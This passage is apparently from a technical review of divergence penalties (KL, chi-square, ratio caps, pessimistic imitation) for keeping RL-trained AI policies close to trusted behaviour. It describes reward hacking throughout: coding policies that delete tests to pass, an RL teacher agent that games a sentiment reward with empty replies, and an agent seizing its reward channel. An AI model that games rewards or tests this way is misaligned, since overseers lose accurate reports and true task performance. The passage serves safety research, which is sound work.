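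Their framework also allows transformations that remove the limit. For instance, converting the quantiles back into normally distributed rewards keeps Z finite but lets the ratio grow without bound. The limit also depends on β. Their best results on general chat came with β = 0.0003, where the limit is about 3,300.

The ratio limit applies only to the optimal policy. With β = 0.1, that policy has a KL of 1.30 nats, but another policy with the same KL could give the one-in-a-million catastrophe a probability of 12%. Measuring a trained policy's KL therefore doesn't show that the limit holds.

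Even a nearly optimal score doesn't show this. A policy's penalised score falls short of the optimum by β times its KL from the optimal policy. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 means a KL of 0.1 nats. That is enough to raise the probability of the catastrophe from one in 100,000 to 1.6%. Real training can easily fall short by this much. Matrenok and colleagues report that with small β, their models improved quickly and later degraded sharply. They attribute this to updates that lower the probability of most training examples without controlling where that probability goes.

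Repeated training also raises the limit. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds of training at β, each using the previous round's policy as the reference, reach the same optimum as one round at β/N. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore raise the limit from 10 to 50. This result assumes that the rewards stay the same. If developers recalculate the quantiles against each new reference, every round can multiply the top outputs' probability by ten, and the limit after five rounds is 100,000.

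### KL penalties in current training

Developers still use KL penalties widely, but no longer by default when training reasoning models. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, call the KL-penalised objective standard. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as maths problems with checkable answers, because it slows training and may not improve results. The paper warns that omitting the penalty risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or an AI judge.

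Recent systems therefore differ in whether they use the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a reasoning model to use tools, sets the KL coefficient to zero. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assess scientific papers, sets it to 0.1 to prevent overoptimization. DeepSeek-V3.2 still includes the penalty in its training objective, which is why its correction to the KL estimate matters.

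A KL term in the code doesn't necessarily keep the policy near a trusted reference. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method collapsed without its KL penalty when the only reward came at the end of the task. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from a recent snapshot of the same policy, so it kept training stable without keeping the policy close to anything people had approved. The gradient regularization paper studies a related method that periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy, and finds that doing so makes the reward more accurate. After each replacement, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

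Many methods without a KL penalty clip each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than, for example, 20% at a time. Clipping does not limit the policy's total distance from the reference distribution, because small changes compound. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of 50 updates ends up about 9,100 times as likely.

Dropping the KL penalty causes a particular problem when the reward is pass or fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0, the objective no longer refers to the base model. Suppose a base coding model passes a set of tests once in 20 attempts, and passes by deleting the tests once in a million attempts. With β = 0, a policy that always deletes the tests scores the same as one that always writes correct code. With any positive β, the only optimal policy raises the probability of each passing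 output by the same factor, at most 20, so it deletes the tests at most once in 50,000 attempts.

When β is very small, though, the optimal policy scores only slightly higher than one that always deletes the tests. At β = 0.001, the difference is 0.011, on a scale where a pass is worth 1, and ordinary noise in training could hide it.

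## The case for the chi-square divergence

The chi-square divergence is a compromise between a KL penalty, which is easy to add to training but lets a policy make rare harms common, and a cap on the likelihood ratio, which prevents this but is hard to check on a trained network. Like KL, it is an average over the policy's behaviour, so developers can put an estimate of it in the training objective. But it averages the likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms, so it penalizes a policy much more heavily for making a rare action common. It also bounds any harm with finite variance under the reference, whereas a KL bound requires the harm's tail to fall exponentially.

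Russo compares KL and chi-square divergence using a reference that takes each of two actions 49% of the time and a third 2% of the time. A policy that always takes one of the common actions has a KL divergence of 0.71 nats and a chi-square divergence of 1.04, while one that always takes the rare action has a KL divergence of 3.91 nats and a chi-square divergence of 49. The divergence for the rare action is therefore 5.5 times as large under KL and 47 times as large under chi-square.

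Suppose training maximises E_P[r] − λ·χ²(P‖Q), where r is the proxy reward and λ is the weight on the divergence penalty. Adding a little probability to an action changes this objective at a rate of r − 2λ(L − 1), up to a constant, where L is the action's likelihood ratio. At the optimum, this rate is the same for every action the policy uses, so L rises linearly with the proxy reward and is zero below some cutoff. Under a KL penalty, L rises exponentially with the proxy reward.

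In the earlier database example, human engineers switch off a transaction log 1% of the time, and the proxy reward does not account for the danger. The three policies below all have an average proxy reward of 6.80.

| Policy | Switches off the log | Largest ratio | Chi-square | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.0 | 5.67 | 1.75 |
| Chi-square-penalised, λ = 0.21 | 13.6% | 13.6 | 4.95 | 1.68 |
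| KL-penalised, β = 1.565 | 28.7% | 28.7 | 8.81 | 1.31 |

The chi-square penalty removes most of the extra risk that the KL-penalised policy takes, without an explicit cap.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

The main argument for chi-square in AI safety starts from a definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the trained boat repeatedly crashed into a wall to collect points instead of finishing laps. Such behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to define, because poor performance alone doesn't make something reward hacking. A system trained on the exact opposite of the true reward would also do badly, but nobody would call that opposite reward a proxy. A system can also end up mediocre without having hacked anything.

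Laidlaw and colleagues answer both questions by comparing the system with a reference policy. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The correlation definition allows the proxy to be wrong in ways that earlier definitions did not. Skalse and colleagues found in 2022 that a proxy is "unhackable" only if it is essentially a rescaled copy of the true reward. Other work assumed that the proxy's error never exceeds some constant. Under the correlation definition, the proxy can be very wrong in situations that rarely or never occur under the reference distribution. A learned reward model also meets the definition if it predicts well on the kind of output in its training data.

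To write the definition down, take the proxy reward, subtract its average under the reference and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the result U, and call the true reward V after the same treatment. The correlation is then

ρ = E_Q[U · V]

### Counting situations as well as actions

For a system that makes a series of decisions, Q and P here are occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

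occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1(situation s and action a at step t)]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor in front makes the shares add up to one. A policy's long-run reward is the average reward over its occupancy measure, so the single-decision mathematics applies unchanged.

The usual alternative compares action distributions, the probabilities that the two policies give to actions in the same situation. But policies with similar action distributions can reach very different states. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step has a similar action distribution, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

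Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the problem affects nearly every penalty on action distributions. Their proof uses a good state that an agent can permanently leave for a bad one. The proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward but matches the true reward in other states, which the agent can't influence. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the reference leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step. A policy that leaves with probability 2% has a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.004 nats at each decision, yet the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from half to two thirds. They construct a version of this example for every increasing penalty based on a divergence in the family that includes KL and chi-square. In each version, some policy improves the penalised score while losing true reward.

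The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because the policy's answer does not affect which prompt it sees. The two KL divergences are equal even if each token counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The distinction remains for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their actions change what they see next.

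### A lower bound on true reward

The theorem that connects this definition to chi-square takes a few lines to prove. Split the standardised proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder W:

U = ρ·V + W

Under the reference, W has mean zero, variance 1 − ρ² and no correlation with V. It represents everything the proxy rewards that isn't true reward. When the policy moves away from the reference, its average proxy gain is therefore

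E_P[U] = ρ·E_P[V] + E_P[W]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for a chi-square ball, the average of W can rise by at most the square root of its variance times the divergence. Subtracting this maximum and dividing by ρ gives

E_P[V] ≥ (E_P[U] − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

The left side is the policy's gain in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations. The right side depends on the proxy, the divergence and the correlation, so a designer can calculate it without observing the new policy's true reward. The policy must never do anything the reference never does, since the chi-square divergence would otherwise be infinite.

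Suppose a policy has a chi-square divergence of 9 and a proxy gain of two standard deviations. If the correlation between the proxy and true reward is 0.8, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with true reward can account for at most √(0.36 × 9) = 1.8 of the gain. At least 0.2 must come from true reward, and dividing by 0.8 gives a guaranteed improvement of 0.25 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the uncorrelated part could account for 2.6, more than the whole gain, and true reward could fall by as much as 1.2 standard deviations.

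These figures are slightly pessimistic. Liu and colleagues calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation, for which the change in true reward is

ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the proxy gain, E_P[U]. The formula comes from splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. Raising the proxy by g already uses up at least g² of the divergence, so only the rest can do damage.

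| Correlation | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.94 |

Both formulas become positive when g exceeds √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), so the exact version changes only how much improvement a designer can promise.

Multiplying the first bound by constants gives a training objective, which is to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ·√(1 − ρ²) times √χ². Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference, and ρ is its correlation with the true reward. The bound is zero for a policy that copies the reference, so it is at least zero for the best policy, whose true reward is therefore no lower than the reference's. But this guarantee requires knowing ρ, and the true reward is unknown. A designer who assumes a correlation of 0.8 when it is actually 0.5 would approve the policy above. Assuming zero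 correlation is the most cautious choice, but it makes copying the reference optimal, because the proxy gain never exceeds the resulting penalty of σ·√χ².

The bound can also fail to support a real improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but no policy has a positive bound. For every correlation, they also construct a task where the policy with the best bound has the highest possible true reward. Developers have to find out by experiment which case applies to a real task.

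### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on five tasks whose true reward they could measure. One was the traffic simulator described earlier, and the other four work as follows:

- In a simulated COVID-19 pandemic, the policy sets the level of restrictions, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- In the diabetes simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts weight on the price of insulin.
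- In the language-model task, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

In every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone produced a policy with lower true reward than the reference.

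An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) estimates the ratios. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference's. The discriminator's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio, and training subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the ratio. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

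The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at the strength that gave the best result. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
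| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-square on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-square on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-square on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
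| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The evidence for penalising occupancy is strong. Penalising state-action occupancy with either divergence beat both action penalties in all four tasks where the distinction matters. In the glucose task, penalising actions did slightly worse than the reference, while the chi-square penalty on state-action occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward.

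The evidence for chi-square over KL is weaker. Chi-square did better in 8 of the 13 direct comparisons, including all four with state-action occupancy, but many differences were small. In the language-model task its lead was 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Its largest advantage was in the gridworld, where it beat training on the true reward. That baseline is meant to show the best achievable result, so its training must have fallen short of the optimum.

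A real designer doesn't know the true reward, so they can't choose the best penalty strength. A more useful finding in practice is that chi-square and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths. However, all the results are averages, and none of the experiments tested for rare, severe failures.

Liu and colleagues built on this work by training policies against their exact worst case. These policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's in all their test environments. They also had higher average reward and less variation over a large range of assumed correlations. A second version requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or comfort. This rules out many implausible true rewards, and designers can see from the worst-case weights which features leave the policy most exposed. Both versions depend on accurate estimates of occupancy.

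### Chi-square preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of answers that annotators have compared. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in their rewards, through a function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under a KL penalty, each answer's reward equals β·log L plus a constant, where L is its likelihood ratio under the optimal policy. DPO therefore substitutes β·log L for the reward and adjusts the policy until it predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible. For each pair, it maximises

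log σ(β·log L(preferred) − β·log L(rejected))

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one term. Their method, chi-square preference optimization, replaces log L with L + log L and limits how large the difference within a pair can get. The new term corresponds to the objective

E_P[r] − β · (χ²/2 + KL)

The chi-square part restrains large ratios. The KL part is included because a pure chi-square penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and then we can no longer infer the rewards of those answers from the policy.

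If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this objective caps L, the ratio of the optimal policy's probability for an answer to the reference's. L + log L can differ by at most 1/β between any two answers, and the smallest ratio is at most 1, so the largest ratio satisfies L + log L ≤ 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, the ratio can't exceed 8.8, whereas under a KL penalty alone it could approach 22,026. The optimal policy's expected harm is therefore at most 8.8 times the reference's, whatever the variance of the harm.

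The chi-square part also makes imperfect training less dangerous. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.1, a policy scoring 0.01 below the optimum could cause the one-in-a-million catastrophe 1.6% of the time. Under the objective above, the average squared difference between the ratios of a policy with the same shortfall and the optimal ratios is at most 0.2, so the probability of the catastrophe is at most about 0.05%. This is still hundreds of times the reference's rate, but about 35 times lower than under KL.

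Huang and colleagues focus on a different guarantee, which concerns how much data the method needs. The coverage of a policy is its average likelihood ratio, C = E_P[L], which equals one plus its chi-square divergence. A policy with high coverage cost (a large C) often gives answers that the data seldom contain. With n comparisons, the method's true reward falls short of any chosen policy's by at most a constant times

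V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of policies the model could represent, and V limits the differences in reward that those policies imply. The guarantee assumes that one of the N policies is the optimum of the objective, and that the designer has set β to suit C.

C depends only on the one policy the designer hopes to match, a property theorists call single-policy concentrability. Matching a policy with a chi-square divergence of 9 from the reference takes about ten times as many comparisons as matching the reference itself to the same accuracy. Methods without suitable protection, including DPO, need data that cover every policy the training might consider, because any poorly covered policy could look better than it is.

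Chi-square achieves this because it bounds how large errors in the learned reward can grow as a policy moves away from the reference. If the root-mean-square error under the reference is ε, then by Cauchy–Schwarz the average error under another policy is at most about ε·√(1 + χ²). A penalty proportional to χ², with coefficient β, eventually grows faster than this bound, so it cancels the error of any policy far from the reference and leaves a loss of at most about ε + ε²/β. KL can stay small while χ² becomes huge, so no KL penalty reliably cancels the error.

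Huang and colleagues show the effect in an example with four possible answers and 1,000 comparisons. The reference gives a safe answer half the time, two rare answers 0.05% of the time each, and a fourth answer the rest of the time. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5, one rare answer has a reward of 1, and the other rare answer and the fourth answer have 0. The learner isn't told which rare answer is the good one, and there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, in which case it may pick the wrong one. If it does, then with β = 0.05 the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, and the chi-square method gives it 0.5% of the time.

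The KL penalty does better with a larger β. With β at about 0.15, its average reward is 0.47, compared with 0.497 for the chi-square method with β at 0.05. This gap is modest, but finding that β for the KL penalty requires knowing the true rewards, and the gap shrinks only slowly as the data grow.

Their experiments used a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

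| β | Passes through the data | Chi-square method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At its best setting, DPO did about as well as the chi-square method, but its performance collapsed when β was small. This is partly expected, because the chi-square method adds a second penalty to the KL penalty, so the same β restrains it more. The results show that the chi-square method tolerates a badly chosen β, which is valuable, but they don't show that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned.

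The data guarantee also depends on the model of annotators. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve single-policy concentrability if annotators' preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The reward in the guarantee is whatever drives the annotators' choices, so it omits any harm they failed to notice.

### Imitating successful attempts

A common way to improve a model is to collect its attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. The developers of Llama and DeepSeek-R1 have used versions of this method. Russo proves that this method, though not designed to do so, exactly solves a chi-square-constrained problem.

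The proof is short for a single decision. Let s(a) be the probability that action a succeeds, and m the reference's overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, successful attempts contain action a with probability Q(a)·s(a)/m, so the likelihood ratio is s(a)/m. It rises in a straight line with the success rate, which is the form of the best policy in a chi-square ball. The size of the ball is

χ² = Var_Q[s] / m²

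This number depends only on how much the success rate varies between the reference's actions, which Russo calls action-influence, so the designer doesn't choose it. It also equals the relative improvement in the success rate, E_Q[s²]/m² − 1.

Russo gives an example with two slot-machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The reference pulls each arm half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. A policy trained to imitate the reference's successes pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time and succeeds 50.005% of the time. The chi-square divergence between the policy and the reference is 0.0001, which equals the relative improvement in success rate. Always pulling the better arm would have improved the success rate by a hundred times as much.

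In every state of a task with many steps, the chi-square divergence, the action-influence and the relative gain from changing one decision in that state are likewise equal. Russo also proves that exactly imitating successes never lowers the success rate. The method fails by barely changing the policy, which developers can detect by comparing the two policies without running new tests.

This safety depends on the success criterion. Developers often count an attempt as a success if its score exceeds a threshold. Russo considers 99 unreliable arms, whose scores average 0.5 and tend to be close to 0 or 1, and one reliable arm, whose scores average 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable arm succeeds 92% of the time and a typical unreliable arm 30%, so imitation strongly favours the reliable arm. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable arm succeeds 1.5% of the time and a typical unreliable arm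 6.4%, so imitation moves away from the reliable arm. His general formula multiplies the gain by the correlation, measured under the reference, between the actions' advantages under the proxy criterion and under the true one, so the policy gets worse when that correlation is negative.

For text generation, imitating the model's successes exactly also caps the ratio, at one over the model's success rate. But a trained network only approximates this policy, and the usual training loss does little to prevent departures from it. For example, a network that imitates successes 99% of the time and does something terrible the other 1% has an excess loss of only 0.01 nats, even if the reference never does the terrible thing.

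### Rare harms and infinite variance

The correlation in the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is measured on the reference's behaviour, where severe harms are rare. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with ordinary true reward, which has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the reference causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, and that the catastrophe is unrelated to the proxy or to ordinary reward. The table shows the results of the exact worst-case formula for the earlier policy, which has a chi-square of 9 and a proxy gain of two standard deviations.

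| Cost of the catastrophe | Actual correlation | Worst change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | +0.26 |
| 100 | 0.796 | +0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.566 | −1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.080 | −20.8 |

A designer who measures the correlation from 100,000 of the reference's decisions has a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If none appears, the measured correlation is about 0.8 in every row, and the designer would promise an improvement in all four cases. The theorem is still true, but one of its inputs is wrong, and ordinary data don't reveal the error.

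Even with the correct correlation, the guarantee covers only average true reward, so ordinary gains can offset catastrophes. In the second row, the policy could cause the catastrophe in about 0.2% of decisions, over 2,000 times the reference's rate, and still earn more true reward than the reference.

Variance, like correlation, is difficult to estimate because much of it can come from events that a sample is unlikely to contain. For the earlier Pareto cost with tail index 3, the variance is 0.75. The largest of 10,000 observations is typically around 22, and costs above that level contribute 0.14 of the 0.75, so a typical sample of that size misses nearly a fifth of the variance. A typical sample of a million observations still misses about 4%.

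If the variance is infinite, as it is for a tail index of 2 or less, the correlation is undefined and the theorem gives no bound, so limiting the chi-square divergence no longer rules out catastrophic Goodhart. This problem can also be hard to detect from a sample, because any finite set of observations has a finite variance, and the formula will return a bound. One warning sign is that the measured variance keeps growing as more data is added. With a tail index of 1.5, a hundred times as much data typically makes it more than four times as large.

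## The case that the reference matters more than the divergence

So far Q has stood for trusted behaviour itself. In practice Q is nearly always a model trained to imitate that behaviour, because nobody can calculate the probability that a person would write a given sentence or take a given action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this substitution can undo the protection, because a policy can stay close to the imitation model while doing things the people being imitated would never do.

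In this section, H is what the trusted people do, and Q is the learned imitation of H. Designers want the policy P to be close to H, but they can only measure how close it is to Q.

### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Suppose H, Q and P are coins, and heads stands for a disaster. H always lands tails. Q, the imitation of H, lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the policy P copies Q exactly. The KL divergence of P from Q is then zero, and that of H from Q is only 0.005 nats. But the KL divergence of P from H is infinite, because P sometimes lands heads and H never does. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

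The problem comes from the direction of the divergence. Training a model Q to imitate people raises the average log-probability it gives to their recorded actions, which is the same as lowering KL(H‖Q), where H is the human distribution. This penalizes Q heavily for missing things people do but hardly at all for adding things they don't, as in the earlier case of a network trained on successful attempts. Safety depends on how large Q/H can get, but training controls only an average of log(H/Q).

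A ratio cap would carry over to the people if Q never overweighted any action too much. Suppose Q gives no action more than M times its probability under H, and the policy gives no action more than B times its probability under Q. Then

P(a) ≤ B · Q(a) ≤ B · M · H(a)

With B = 10 and M = 3, the policy does at most thirty times the people's expected harm. A weaker condition is more realistic. If Q breaks the limit M only on a set of actions with total probability δ under Q, then for any catastrophe E

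P(E) ≤ B · (M · H(E) + δ)

We can't estimate δ from human records, because most of it lies on outputs that people seldom or never produce. Someone would have to draw outputs from Q and judge whether a person might have produced them. If the judges found no bad imitations in 10,000 draws and made no mistakes, δ would be below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. With a cap of 10, a δ of 0.0003 would still add 0.003 to the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

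If Q sometimes takes a disastrous action that people never take, no ball around Q rules that action out, because every ball contains Q itself. The choice of divergence still matters, because some balls let a policy repeat Q's mistakes far more often than others do.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for an optimizer

Cohen and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, even for an ideal imitator, the problem shrinks extremely slowly as imitation improves.

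Their imitator is Bayesian. It averages the predictions of many programs that might describe how people act, weighting each by its prior plausibility and its success in predicting the record. They study a version called Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable predictor and halves a program's prior weight with each extra bit of length. No computer can run this, but theorists use it as a model of very careful, open-minded learning.

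For any program on the list, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E, which has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum proxy reward. The second program is longer by Δ bits, which describe the event, the proxy and how close to the maximum to get, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. The human record can't lower that ratio, because both programs predict everything in it identically.

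The same trick works for every program on the list. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that predict near-optimal pursuit of the proxy. Write P* for the policy that pursues it. Every later sequence of actions then satisfies

Q(sequence) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · P*(sequence)

The logarithm of the ratio is at most Δ bits, so the KL divergence is also at most Δ bits, however long P* runs. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or about 693 nats, a lifetime budget of that size would be enough. That averages less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions.

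More training data affects the bound only by making some events no longer new, so that the simplest new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The arrival of a particular moment counts as an event, and some later moment always has a short description, such as a very round number. An agent can copy the imitator until then, using none of its divergence budget, and then switch to different behavior. They see a similar problem in self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

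Cohen and colleagues assume, separately from the theorem, that P* is harmful. They base this on earlier work, according to which an agent rewarded through some channel in the real world could secure the most reward by taking control of that channel away from people. Where a near-maximal proxy score is harmless, the theorem gives no reason to expect harm.

It is also a weaker objection to ratio caps than to KL budgets. The proof bounds the ratio for every sequence, so a cap of 2^Δ would also allow P*, but a small cap would not. Suppose Δ is 20, and the imitator gives P* no more than the minimum weight, about one in a million. An optimizer can then amplify this small error dangerously under a KL budget of 13.9 nats, which allows the policy to follow P* with certainty. A ratio cap of 10 allows it only about once in 100,000.

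Cohen and colleagues don't make this comparison. They ask whether KL is the wrong choice and answer that "other metrics behave much worse", but the only other metric they analyse is total variation. Their second theorem shows that when a policy maximises the proxy within a total variation limit, the only actions it makes more likely than under the reference are those that maximise the proxy. If any other action had gained probability, shifting some of that probability to an optimal action would raise the reward without increasing the distance. This holds even when the reference imitates the people perfectly. KL, chi-square and the ratio cap at least rule out actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

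### The silent teacher

To test whether this happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without further training as an assistant, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference for the teacher. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

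They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token and couldn't make it work. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they made the penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn anything. So they built a network that mixes its own output with Mixtral's in proportions that keep the KL for the whole episode within a budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

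The agents learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the teacher tends to draw one from the student, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, or 0.5. The first few empty replies use up much of the allowed divergence, because Mixtral gives them low probability. After that, Mixtral is likely to continue the pattern, so further empty replies add almost no divergence. With 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which fits more scored replies into the episode. It could not make that switch with 10 nats, and it kept up the empty replies with only moderate success.

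GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first-named teacher.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the episode to 512 tokens left the share of empty replies about the same with a budget of 10 nats and raised it with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. This happened even though the budget per token halved, which might be expected to make the agent more like Mixtral.

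The experiment combined a loose budget with a flawed reference, so it doesn't show which matters more. A policy that always does something the reference does once in 22,026 episodes has a KL of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so they infer that the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. That seems likely, but they had no way to measure it, and Mixtral doesn't imitate any particular group of teachers whom people trust. Even with Mixtral as the reference, a ratio cap of 10 on whole episodes would have kept mutual silence to at most ten times Mixtral's own rate, which is presumably tiny.

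A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compares the paper's result to adversarial examples, where a small, carefully chosen change to an image makes a classifier give almost any answer. In both cases, an optimizer searches a small neighbourhood for where a learned model is most wrong.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out. It doesn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple to describe, because the behaviour amplified in the experiment, silence, is simple for other reasons. Silence is also merely unhelpful, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about catastrophes.

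### Taking the lowest plausible probability

To fix this, they replace the average over programs with a minimum. Suppose three models of human drivers in the earlier highway merge example all fit the record well.

| | Merge | Wait | Block | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | – |
| Model C | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
| Equal average | 0.893 | 0.097 | 0.010 | – |
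| Pessimistic imitator | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

The average still blocks the ramp 1% of the time, and an optimizer could amplify that probability. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities add up to 0.90, so with the remaining probability of 0.10, the imitator asks a person to decide.

If the true model of the drivers is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the true probability, so M, as defined above, is 1. Any policy within a given KL of the pessimistic imitator is then within the same KL of the drivers, and the same holds for a ratio cap. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

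This fixes the reference distribution but doesn't change the divergence. A policy in a KL ball around the actual people's behaviour can still make their rare catastrophes common. The fix is complete only for things people never do, because the policy then never does them either.

The guarantee depends on which models count as plausible. The method for choosing them comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which ranks models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If the true model started with prior weight w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w, so setting α = w/100 gives at least 99% confidence. The designer doesn't know w and has to guess it. If the true model isn't on the list, the guarantee is void, and Cohen et al. admit that this will be the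 case in many realistic settings.

The cost is the asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. So asking must eventually become rare. The bound itself is useless as a forecast. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, it comes to about 5 × 10^19, which would permit a question at every step for longer than any system will run.

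Their simulation went far better. The imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting from 531,441 possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the human agent for help an average of about 487 times across 20 runs. Clients would quit if they had strong evidence that their recommendations came from the wrong distribution, and none quit. But the true model was among the candidates, and the clients' preferences never changed.

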